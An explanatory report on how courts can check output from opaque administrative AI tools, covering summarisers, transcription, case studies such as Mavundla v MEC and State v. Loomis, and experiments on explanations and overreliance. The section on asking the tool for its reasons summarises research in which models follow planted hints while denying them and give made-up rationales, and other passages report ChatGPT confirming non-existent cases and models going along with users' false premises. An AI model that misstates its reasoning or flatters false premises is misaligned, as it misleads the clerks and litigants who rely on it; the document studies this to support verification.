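# Checking the output of opaque administrative AI tools in courts

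## What administrative AI tools do in courts and what makes them opaque

Courts use artificial intelligence (AI) tools for much of their office work, including transcribing hearings, sorting filings and blacking out private details in documents. For example, a clerk may receive a two-page summary that a tool produced from a 300-page filing in under a minute, and have to decide whether it can go into the case file. The summary reads well and names the parties, the relief they want and the main exhibits. But the clerk cannot tell from the summary why it includes one exhibit and omits another, or whether the date in its second paragraph came from the filing. *Guidance for implementing AI in courts*, from the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises American courts, lists summarising among the low-risk tasks with which a court should start. It also advises courts to assume that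 AI output may contain errors.

The clerk's summariser is an administrative tool because it supports the work of the court and does not decide cases. A decision-making tool produces output that decides, or directly informs, a ruling about a person's rights. A tool is opaque when the people using it cannot see or follow how it produced its output. The Action Committee, a Canadian advisory body on court modernisation, writes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Courts to Enhance Court Operations* that opacity is a problem for users of both kinds of tool, but "to a much lesser degree" with administrative ones.

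### The kinds of tool

Administrative tools differ a great deal in what they produce, and some products do more than one job.

- Summarising tools condense long documents. In February 2026 half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County got access to Learned Hand, a product that boils down hundreds of pages of motions, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. It also drafts tentative rulings, so the one product straddles the line between administrative and decision-making tools.
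- Drafting tools write first versions of notices, letters and routine orders. Drafting and editing came out as the most common use of AI among the state court professionals who answered a survey for the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026).
- Transcription tools turn a recording into text. One judge in that survey had lost a clerk to funding problems and now uses a combination of AI tools to transcribe hearings and to compare material with case law.
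- Translation tools include SUVAS, which the Supreme Court of India developed to move legal documents between English and India's regional languages, according to *Ethical Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence in Judiciary* (2025).
- Handwriting readers turn handwritten pages into searchable text. Two of the federal judges who answered the survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, said that they would welcome one for the handwritten filings of people without lawyers.
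- Filing checkers compare a document with the court's formal requirements, as Brief QC has done at the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit since June 2025, according to Ohio Appeals' *Brief QC overview* (2025).
- Redaction and scheduling tools are both in use at the D.C. Courts, the local courts of Washington, which Murph (2026), in *Guardrails First*, describes in some detail.
- Chatbots answer questions. Florida has one that walks people without lawyers through court filings in several languages, as Saxena (2026) notes in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*. The D.C. Courts launched an internal one this year so that staff can look up court policies.

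### How the software turns an input into an output

Three quite different kinds of software do this work, and a clerk's chance of following what happened depends heavily on which kind is running.

A rule-based program carries out instructions that a person wrote. The finance division of the D.C. Courts has for years used a bot for some of its account reconciliations. Such a program might take each payment in the ledger, look for a bank entry with the same amount and date, mark the pair as matched if it finds one, and otherwise list the payment for a person to examine. A clerk could follow the same instructions by hand and get the same result. If the result were wrong, the clerk could find the instruction that caused the error.

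A trained classifier sorts inputs into categories without anyone having written its rules. Suppose a court wants software to pick out motions for an extension of time. Developers collect thousands of old filings that staff have already labelled, and a training program adjusts a numerical weight for each word until its labels match the staff's as often as possible. Say "extension" gets a weight of 2.1, "deadline" 1.3 and "dismiss" −1.8, and every filing starts from a baseline of −1.0. A new filing that contains the first two words scores −1.0 + 2.1 + 1.3 = 2.4. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts this into a probability of about 92%. If the filing also contains "dismiss", the score drops to 0.6 and the probability to about 65%, and the court might send such a filing to a person.

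A clerk with the list of weights could redo that sum, but would not find a reason for the 1.3. That value was chosen because it fitted the old filings. If those filings were unusual in some way, the weight will be off even though no line in the program looks wrong. Many classifiers now in use are neural networks, which are far bigger than this one and have many layers of weights that feed into each other. Retracing their calculations by hand quickly becomes impractical.

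A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and most summarising and drafting tools, produces text in small pieces called tokens, which may be words or parts of words. The software splits the filing and the user's instruction into tokens and converts each into a list of numbers. It combines these numbers with billions of weights, fixed during training, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A two-page summary takseveral hundred rounds. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so the software can produce two different summaries of the same filing.

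Nobody could trace a language model's computation by hand. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token. A clerk doing one operation per second would need about 4,400 years to complete them.

The procedure also has no built-in step that compares the finished sentence with the filing, although a vendor can add one. The filing makes some continuations much more probable than others, and most of the time that is enough to keep the sentence accurate. When it is not, the tool can produce a hallucination, which is content presented as fact that has no basis in the tool's sources or in the world. One judge told Jaitley et al. about a colleague who had used AI to summarise the facts in a transcript and found that the summary included a witness who had never testified. The story is second-hand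 and the judge did not name the tool. Still, it illustrates the problem for the clerk with the two-page summary, since an invented witness looks the same on the page as a real one.

### Transparency, explainability and verification

People often use "transparency", "explainability" and "verification" interchangeably. Transparency is the availability of information about whether the court uses a tool, what the tool was built from, how it was tested and how it works. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a true and understandable account of why the tool produced a particular output. Verification means checking an output against something independent of the tool, such as the source document, the recording or the law report.

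The D.C. Courts' *AI Glossary for Court Staff* has entries for the first two, which overlap heavily because both concern how a system makes decisions. It has no entry for verification. The closest is validation, which it defines as testing a system to make sure that it works as intended. But validating a system does not verify each of its outputs. If a court validates a summariser on fifty old filings in March, a clerk using it in June still has to check whether the summary of a particular filing is right.

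A tool can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. The D.C. Courts decline, for security reasons, to disclose which language model they use internally, so transparency is poor in that respect. But an employee who asks the chatbot how many days of notice a leave request needs can check the answer against the leave policy in a minute. Conversely, the developer of a summariser might publish everything about it, including the weights, code and test results. If the tool condenses a 3,000-page trial record, that documentation is little help in checking whether the summary omits something material, because the check requires someone who knows the record.

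A tool can also be explainable without being transparent. A rule-based filing checker is easy to explain to anyone allowed to read its rules, but the vendor may refuse to disclose them. A language model will produce an explanation of its output whenever a user requests one, but a fluent explanation may not accurately describe how the model computed that output.

Verification matters most for the clerk because it is the only one of the three that directly tests whether the summary is correct, and it can work even when nobody understands the tool. Transparency and explainability mainly help the clerk decide where to look.

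### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell argued in a 2016 paper that writers on algorithms had been conflating three kinds of opacity, which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls intentional, illiterate and intrinsic. Burrell was writing before large language models reached ordinary offices, and the blog's version is mostly about the people a system affects. The division works just as well for the staff who operate a system, and it is useful because each kind of opacity has a different remedy.

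Intentional opacity occurs when a vendor keeps its model, training data or test results secret, usually to protect a product from competitors. A court can also be the one keeping the secret, as with the D.C. chatbot. To reduce vendor secrecy, a court can require, before signing a contract, that the vendor name the underlying model, hand over error rates from its tests and give notice before changing versions. The National Center for State Courts tells courts to review vendor contracts, terms of service and security policies carefully, and a court can ask for these terms during that review. However, many products run on a model that the vendor licenses from another company, and the vendor can pass on only what that company discloses.

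Illiterate opacity comes from the user's lack of technical knowledge. The information exists, and a clerk may even have it, but someone who has never read a table of error rates will learn little from one. Training reduces this problem, and courts could provide much more of it. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey, 39% of respondents said their court provides AI training, and only 11% said it is both provided and required for their role. About a third said they were not at all knowledgeable about AI. In Jaitley and colleagues' survey of federal judges, 45.5% said their court administration had offered no training, and a further 15.7% were not sure. A short course will not enable anyone to trace how a language model produced its output, but it can teach a clerk that the model generates text by probability, so a confident tone is no evidence of accuracy.

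Intrinsic opacity comes from the model's size and from weights that do not correspond to reasons a person would give. Contracts and training courses do not remove it. Even a court that had every weight and hired the engineers who trained the model could not get a full account of why a summary omitted an exhibit. A court can avoid this opacity in tasks that do not call for such a model. A simple program can check a brief against a word limit, so using a language model for that adds opacity without any benefit. Summarising a 300-page filing is different because no one has managed to write down rules for doing it well.

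### How widely courts use these tools

Few figures on adoption exist, and the most careful ones concern judges. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 federal judges, and 112 replied. Daniel Linna, a co-author, says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use was based on a random sample. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, 22.4% used one weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used one. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way on a question that splits judges evenly, but it accounts only for chance. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, or judges who would rather not discuss their use may have declined to.

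Answers to a later question in the same survey also make the 60% figure less certain. When asked what they used AI for, 51% of judges said they did not use it in their work, but fifteen of those judges had just reported using a named tool. The true share of users among respondents is probably between 50% and 60%, depending on what a judge counts as use.

Administrative work makes up a small part of the total. Legal research led at 30.0%, while 4.5% of judges (five people) reported a use under managing case files and administrative tasks, which includes transcription. This undercounts administrative use in the broader sense, because summaries and case timelines are counted separately, under reviewing and analysing documents, which 31.8% of judges reported.

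None of this measures what staff do. The survey asked judges about other people in their chambers, and 45% said those people did not use AI. But several judges said they did not know, and under-reporting is more likely than over-reporting, according to the survey report. Chambers are also only part of a court. The survey did not cover the clerk's office, which receives filings, keeps the docket and sends out notices. There is some activity there. The clerk of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit put current and possible future use of AI in case processing on the agenda of a February 2026 talk to lawyers, Cayce's *What's New in the Clerk's Office* (2026). Nobody seems to have counted how much there is across the country.

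For state courts, the best recent source is the Thomson Reuters Institute's August 2026 survey, which includes clerks and administrators. It had only 116 respondents, and the institute belongs to a company that sells AI tools to the legal profession. Just over 10% said their court had built AI into its operations, and another 17% said it planned to within a year. Only 2% used AI for scheduling. In the previous year's survey, 17% of 443 respondents said their court was using generative AI (LawSites, 2025, *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises*). The questions differed, so the change from 17% to just over 10% does not show a decline.

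People who work in courts use AI more widely than the courts themselves have adopted it. An overwhelming majority of the 2026 respondents use AI in their work in some capacity, mostly through public platforms such as ChatGPT. This weakens the remedy for secrecy, because a court can negotiate for test results and notice of changes only with a company it buys from. An employee who uses a public chatbot has accepted the provider's standard terms, and the court may not know the tool is in use.

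## Why an opaque tool's output is hard to check

Court supervisors already review summaries, draft orders and letters every day, and they can usually ask the people who wrote them about the work. Suppose a junior colleague, rather than an AI summariser, has condensed the 300-page filing into two pages. The clerk reviewing the summary can ask her which parts she read closely. If Exhibit 12 is missing, she might explain that it repeats Exhibit 9, and the clerk can open both to check. She may admit that she skimmed the last forty pages. The clerk also knows from her earlier work that she is reliable on dates but weaker on accounts, and so checks the accounts more carefully.

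Colleagues can't always explain accurately how they reached a conclusion. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people often reach an answer by fast intuition and then justify it with slower reasoning that does not match how they found it. Still, the colleague can remember opening Exhibit 12, and she is accountable for what she tells the clerk.

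### What a colleague supplies and a tool does not

A colleague's notes can usually be traced to specific pages, but a sentence from a language model carries no record of where its content came from. Some products attach page references, which help a great deal, but these are also output, so someone has to open the page and check that it supports the sentence. Courts already require digital evidence to be traceable. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) describes an election dispute in which Bulgaria's Constitutional Court did not accept fragments of a voting machine's memory without the official protocols that went with them. A summary without page references is hard to trace in much the same way.

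Unlike a colleague, an AI tool can keep the same name while the model behind it changes. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, notes that performance is often unstable even within one named version. A clerk who found twenty good summaries in the spring has therefore learned how the tool performed then, which may not be how it performs now. Williams adds that experience with one task may not carry over to another. He imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then uses it to draft arguments from many long ones, a task that may differ from the first in ways the lawyer cannot see.

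A wrong date from a language model reads just like a right one, whereas a tired colleague may leave a blank, write "check this" in the margin or produce a paragraph that makes no sense. Some of a model's wrong answers do contradict themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT argue for the wrong answer to each of twelve factual questions, then compared the statements within each response. Three of the twelve responses contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. The other nine were consistent. Because the researchers had asked for wrong answers, this does not tell a court how often ordinary errors show, but it does mean that a text can argue for something false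 without a visible flaw.

### Asking the tool for its reasons

A clerk who is puzzled by a summary can ask the tool about it. If the clerk types "Why did you leave out Exhibit 12?", the tool will answer within seconds, and the answer might be that Exhibit 12 repeats Exhibit 9. But the model generates this answer the same way it generated the summary, and nothing in that process requires the answer to describe the calculations behind the summary.

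Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what caused the output, a definition that *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) takes from work on interpreting models. Most of the recent tests of faithfulness concern a model's "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Some products show this reasoning to the user, and it looks much like the account of reasons that an opaque tool otherwise lacks.

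One common test checks whether a model's explanation mentions something known to have changed its answer. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and finds that it usually answers B. She then adds a hint that points to C. If the answers move to C, the hint caused the change, since nothing else was different, and a faithful explanation would have to mention it. According to the literature review in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 both ran tests of this sort and found that models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases in which models trained to reason at length before answering wrote that they saw no hint in the question, even though their answers demonstrably depended on one.

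*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes experiments in which merely reordering the answer options changed the model's choice. The model then gave a logical-sounding rationale that had nothing to do with the order. When experimenters included the correct answer in the prompt, models often made up a derivation that arrived at it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes work in which other researchers altered the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it. If a model gives the same final answer after someone has corrupted a crucial step, the answer probably did not depend on that step. There is also evidence of the reverse problem, which *Opening the Black Box* calls "silent error corrections". In these cases, the written reasoning contains a mistake that the model corrects internally without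 recording the correction in the text.

*Lie to Me* cites a more encouraging comparison, in which the written reasoning of three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) was substantially more faithful than that of their non-reasoning counterparts. However, the comparison used only one set of exam questions and one type of hint, which played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. Adding up a long schedule of costs may be such a task, because the model uses the written subtotals to calculate the final sum. Deciding which exhibits to mention in a summary probably is not, because a model can write a fluent summary without first writing out its reasons.

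Multiple-choice questions with planted hints differ greatly from a 300-page filing, and these tests do not yield an error rate that a court could use. They do show that a stated reason may be true or false and that a clerk cannot tell which from its wording. A false reason can also send the checker to the wrong place. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. The written reasoning reports no obstacles, so the engineers look for the wrong fault. Similarly, a clerk who is told that Exhibit 12 is a duplicate will compare it with Exhibit 9. If the model in fact handles everything near the end of a long file badly, that comparison will not reveal the problem, and Exhibits 20 to 25 may be missing too.

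Asking the tool further questions does not seem to help much either. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person then went through the same questions again with a list of suggested follow-ups, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation, for the model's confidence, or for reasons why the answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases the person gave the same answer as before, and in the other three a wrong answer became right. People's confidence fell in eight cases but rose in 19, far more than the three in which their answers improved. The sample is very small and the model is old, so the exact numbers matter little.

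### Mavundla v MEC

A South African judge tried this kind of questioning in *Mavundla v MEC*, which the High Court in Pietermaritzburg decided in January 2025. The applicant's lawyers had cited nine cases in support of leave to appeal. Only two existed, and one of those had the wrong citation, according to Matthee and Stopforth's (2025) case note, *The Importance of Ethical and Responsible AI Training in Law Schools*. A trainee had supplied the citations. The advocate who relied on them in court admitted that she had not checked them and blamed pressure of work.

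Judge Elsja-Marie Bezuidenhout then typed the citation of one of the missing cases, "Pieterse", into ChatGPT. ChatGPT falsely replied that the case existed and concerned the powers of the Public Protector, South Africa's watchdog over public administration, as Moonstone's *AI in legal research under scrutiny after fake case citations* reports from the judgment. It also wrongly described the case as relevant to the point for which the lawyers had cited it. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) adds that ChatGPT confirmed a second case that the court could not find and named the judge who had supposedly decided it.

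This case does not establish that ChatGPT invented the citations. TechCentral's *South African lawyers in big trouble for using AI* reports that the trainee denied using ChatGPT, and that the judge thought it likely that the firm had relied on AI but described the real source of the citations as "unknown". The judge's test of the tool was also brief and informal. Tools that search a database of real judgments make this kind of error less often, but they still make it.

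The failure fits what researchers have measured elsewhere. When a prompt contains a realistic citation, a model is likely to continue with a realistic description of the case, whether or not the case exists. Williams cites research by Dahl and colleagues on "contra-factual bias", a model's tendency to accept a false premise in a legal question. *Opening the Black Box* describes a similar finding outside law, that models frequently go along with a user's mistaken premise, even when they have the correct information, and generate plausible reasons for doing so. If a clerk asks "The hearing was on 14 March, wasn't it?", the tool may likewise agree even if the date is wrong.

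Before she opened ChatGPT, the judge had already looked for the cases in the official law reports and on SAFLII, a public website of South African judgments, and had not found them. This search could verify the citations because the law reports do not depend on whatever produced the citations. In a later South African case, *FJL v TGO*, Judge Ingrid Opperman distinguished AI "as an assistant" from AI as "decision-maker or verifier of last instance", as Mawson quotes her. An AI tool can help to find a case, but its output should not be treated as proof that the case exists.

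### Errors in the text and errors missing from it

A reader who sees a fabricated case in the output can look it up. Williams classes fabricated cases, misquoted sources and misstated holdings as errors of commission, which are errors present in the output. An error of omission is something material that the output leaves out, such as a controlling precedent or an important fact. Nothing in the text points to what is missing. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

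A small example shows the difference in checking time. A witness has sworn a 40-page affidavit with 14 exhibits, marked A to N. A tool has produced a one-page summary that contains ten dates and mentions eight of the exhibits. The summary has two errors. It dates a payment 3 June, but the date in the affidavit is 3 July. It also omits Exhibit K, a letter in which the witness agreed to a later deadline. The times below are assumptions, but they are realistic enough to compare the checks.

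| What the clerk does | Time | Wrong date | Missing Exhibit K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the summary | 2 minutes | Not found | Not found |
| Looks up all ten dates in the affidavit | 10 minutes | Found | Not found |
| Looks up all ten dates with page references | About 3 minutes | Found | Not found |
| Compares the exhibit list with the summary and opens the six that it does not mention | About 26 minutes | Not found | Found, if the clerk sees why it matters |
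| Reads the whole affidavit, exhibits and summary together | 80 minutes or more | Found | Found |

To find a wrong date in a summary of an affidavit, a clerk can take a claim from the summary and search the affidavit for it. This work grows with the length of the summary, and a longer affidavit adds little to it. To find an exhibit that the summary omits, a clerk who checks by reading has to go through the affidavit itself, and the work grows with every page. Courts most want summaries of their longest documents, which take the most work to check for omissions.

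It also affects how much time the tool saves. Someone who wrote the summary by hand would spend 80 minutes reading and perhaps 30 writing. A clerk who reads everything to check the tool's version saves only the 30 minutes of writing. Checking the output can therefore use up most of the time the tool saved, which Williams calls the "verification-value paradox." A clerk who checks only the dates saves far more time but risks not noticing that something like Exhibit K is missing.

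Williams's claim that only redoing the work will reveal an omission seems a little too strong. The clerk found Exhibit K in about a third of the time by using the exhibit list, which exists independently of the summary. The clerk still had to open six exhibits, five of which the summary may have been right to leave out, but did not have to start again. This shortcut fails for anything that no list covers. If the witness had made the same concession in the middle of paragraph 57, someone would have had to read that paragraph to find it.

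Some administrative work already comes with such a list. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, a South African dispute over a repossessed Mercedes, the judge had ChatGPT reconcile the borrower's payments with the bank's ledger. The judge disclosed this in the judgment and wrote that the reconciliation was accurate. Each payment either has a matching ledger entry or does not, and an omitted payment would normally make the totals differ. Arthur Goldstuck, a technology analyst whom Mawson interviewed, sees real value in this use if the judge checks the output against the original records, including what the tool left out and what it assumed.

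Lawyers already deal with a version of the omission problem in technology-assisted review, where software picks out the relevant documents from a large collection before a trial. The collection is fixed, so the lawyers can estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that the software found. Williams points out that a generated document has no such fixed population. Nobody has an agreed count of the facts that belong in a summary. For an old filing, a court could list in advance what a good summary must contain, then count how many of those points appear. But somebody has to read the filing closely to make the list, and nobody has done that yet for a filing that arrived today.

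### Whether more explanation would help

Explanations seem a natural remedy for an opaque tool, and designers have tried for years to help people work with AI by adding them to its recommendations. Fok and Weld reviewed the resulting experiments to find out why explanations so often fail to produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

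They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If the AI's output is only that a route to the exit exists, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the output also shows the route, the person can trace it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall, which is easier than finding the route.

The same type of explanation can be enough to check one answer but not another. Fok and Weld compare two cases in which the AI highlights a passage of text. In one, the question is where Einstein was born, and the highlighted words, from a trusted source, place his birth in Ulm, which answers the question. In the other, the question is whether a film review is positive. The AI highlights praise for the special effects, but the review as a whole is damning, so someone who reads only the highlighted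 words will agree with the wrong answer. In a court, a person can use a highlighted passage to check the payment date in a summary, but not to check whether the summary is fair to both sides.

Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier papers and judge that the explanation did not enable verification in 24 of them. In 21 of those 24, the person and the AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score. In all five tasks where the explanation did enable verification, the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. The split is impressive but may be too clean, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published. Two of the tasks involved questions about long texts, which is closest to the clerk's position. An interactive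 rationale helped in one of them, but a fixed written rationale did not help in the other.

For a single isolated decision, Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness less important than its verifiability. If a tool attributes a date to paragraph 14, the clerk can check whether the date is there, and it makes no difference whether the model really used that paragraph. A printout of every weight in a large model would be perfectly faithful but useless for checking the date. Faithfulness matters more to people who want to find out why a tool keeps making a certain mistake, or to predict where it will fail next.

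Verifiable explanations don't necessarily reveal what an AI has left out. Fok and Weld describe a version of the maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. The AI picks an exit and draws the route to it. The person can confirm that the route works, but not whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld expect that this explanation would not help, but that showing the best route to each exit would. They had not tested this. Summaries have much the same problem. Page references can show that each sentence has support, but the clerk still doesn't know what is on the pages that no sentence cites.

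#### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the maze idea on people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They suspected that people who accept wrong AI answers are often choosing to avoid the effort of checking them. Reading an explanation of a text can take as long as reading the text, and when it does, many people will read neither and accept the answer. If this is right, explanations should help when they make checking much less work than doing the task.

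In their first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes with four possible exits. The mazes were easy (a grid of 10 by 10), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route ran through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

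The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but made no notable difference in the easy and medium ones. The researchers' theory had predicted an effect in the medium mazes too, but their further experiments were consistent with the theory. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

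This is partly encouraging for court tools, because a long filing, like a hard maze, is slow to work through. Reading the filing takes hours and looking up a page reference takes seconds, so references should be worth checking. But every wrong answer in the experiment came with a visible fault, such as a line running through a wall, and a summary that omits Exhibit K shows no such fault.

#### Explanations and source links

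Kim and colleagues' main experiment is more directly relevant because it used language model output. In August 2024 they surveyed 320 adults in the United States online, and they analysed 308 responses after excluding people who, for example, had failed an attention check. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from "Theta", which the researchers presented as a prototype AI system. They had prepared all of Theta's answers in advance, and half were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three clickable source links, or with both. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

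| What came with Theta's answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to go along with Theta whether it was right or wrong. People rated the justifications for wrong and right answers almost equally, at about 5.5 out of 7. Source links worked better, since they raised accuracy in both columns. The middle column of figures matters most for someone whose job is to catch errors, and there the links did best without an explanation.

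Even so, people given only source links accepted 68.2% of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who did not. The links may not account for the whole difference, because careful people may click more. Clicking also roughly doubled the time per question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes, the same burden that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe.

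People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but they still agreed with 69.7% of such answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The researchers suggest that highlighting contradictions for users might reduce overreliance, although contradictions would be harder to find in a longer or more technical text.

The conditions in this experiment were harsher than those in a court office. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look plausible. The participants also didn't know the subject and had little to lose. A clerk who knows the case and has to answer for the summary would presumably click the links more often. However, the links in the experiment were real and relevant, and a court cannot assume that of every product.

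A general warning can make a clerk more suspicious of every summary without helping her pick out the bad ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. Each person answered alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. The researchers had altered the advice by adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain parts or leaving the answer implicit. All three changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

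### Models simple enough to read

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not using opaque models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm. A black box is a model that is too complicated for a person to understand or that its owner keeps secret. A separate explanation of such a model is an approximation and may be wrong. An interpretable model's calculation is simple enough to read directly, so a person checking it doesn't have to rely on an approximation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box.

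Rudin's argument is aimed at decisions about people, including those in criminal justice, but it also applies to some of a court's administrative work. The small classifier for extension motions, with its weights for "extension", "deadline" and "dismiss", is an interpretable model. A supervisor can see that "dismiss" makes the classifier less likely to label a filing an extension motion, and can object that some extension motions mention dismissal. If a classifier like that sorts a court's old filings as accurately as a neural network, the court has little reason to choose the neural network.

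An interpretable model does not necessarily make its user better at catching errors. Fok and Weld cite studies that found no significant difference in people's decisions between models that were interpretable by design and black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Interpretability mainly helps whoever maintains the tool, who can find and fix a bad weight, but a clerk still has to open a motion to check whether it is in the right queue.

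No readable model summarises, transcribes or translates nearly as well as the opaque ones, but a court can run a readable program alongside an opaque tool. A short script could list every exhibit label in the affidavit and flag those missing from the summary. Anyone could follow how it works, and it would have flagged Exhibit K in a second, along with five other exhibits that may not matter. The clerk would still have to decide which of the six belong in the summary.

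*The Secrets of Machine Learning* names handwriting recognition as a typical low-stakes use, the kind for which the field originally developed its methods. A court usually doesn't need to worry much that its handwriting reader is a black box, since a misread word in a letter wastes only a minute of someone's time. But the stakes are no longer low if the same software misreads the date on a prisoner's handwritten petition and makes the petition look late.

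## Decision-making tools and low-risk administrative tools

Opacity makes it hard to assess a tool's accuracy and risks such as a company misappropriating sensitive information. The Action Committee calls this "particularly problematic" for decision-making tools and much less of a concern for administrative ones. If software that reads handwriting gets the date on a prisoner's petition wrong, a clerk can compare its output with the handwritten page, but a defendant who thinks that software has overestimated his risk of committing another crime has no such page to check.

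The committee doesn't explain the difference. Its guidance covers only uses it regards as lower-risk (administrative functions, legal analysis and research) and does not cover AI in decision-making. European Union law, however, treats much legal analysis as high-risk. A court therefore needs to know the reasons for the distinction, especially when it has to classify a tool that nobody else has classified.

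### Why opacity matters more for decisions

A court that sends someone to prison owes that person reasons and a chance to contest them. In *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) compare an opaque system to an accuser the defendant cannot face and a witness the defendant cannot cross-examine. They want the defence to know what data the system used, where that data came from and how the system reached its recommendation from it. They would accept a clear description of the method instead of published source code, provided outsiders can test whether the system performs as its developer claims.

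Moore and colleagues see little cause for concern when people use AI to take notes or check grammar. They would even accept opaque systems for translating speech, but not in the justice system. This exception matters for court staff because a mistranslated answer in a hearing may become evidence.

A wrong decision also does more harm than an administrative error, and the harm is harder to reverse. If a judge wrongly refuses bail, the defendant may lose his job or home, and releasing him a month later does not restore the time he spent in jail. If a sorting tool puts a motion in the wrong queue, someone can usually move it to the right one.

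Finally, a decision-making tool's output often can't be checked against an independent right answer. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 defendants a 60% probability of rearrest within two years. If the court releases them all and the police rearrest 58, the estimate was about right for the group. But this doesn't show that 60% was right for any one of them, because each person either was or wasn't rearrested. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail because of his score, nobody will know what he would have done if released. A clerk can check a summary, which can make up for the tool's poor transparency and explainability, but a defendant can't verify his risk score, so he depends much more on the tool being transparent and explainable.

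### State v. Loomis

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin dealt with a tool of this kind in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS rates three risks on a scale of one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

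Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how COMPAS weighed the facts about him. The developer has also said he did not design COMPAS for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

Loomis argued that he could not verify that the court was sentencing him on accurate information. The justices replied that he could check some of it. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about him, including how often the police had arrested him (12 times) and how often he had faced a new charge or arrest while on probation (four times). He could compare these with his own record, but he could not check whether COMPAS gave twelve arrests too much weight. An expert for the defence testified that a sentencing court does not know whether COMPAS compares a defendant with people from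 Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and they could not settle the point because the method was secret.

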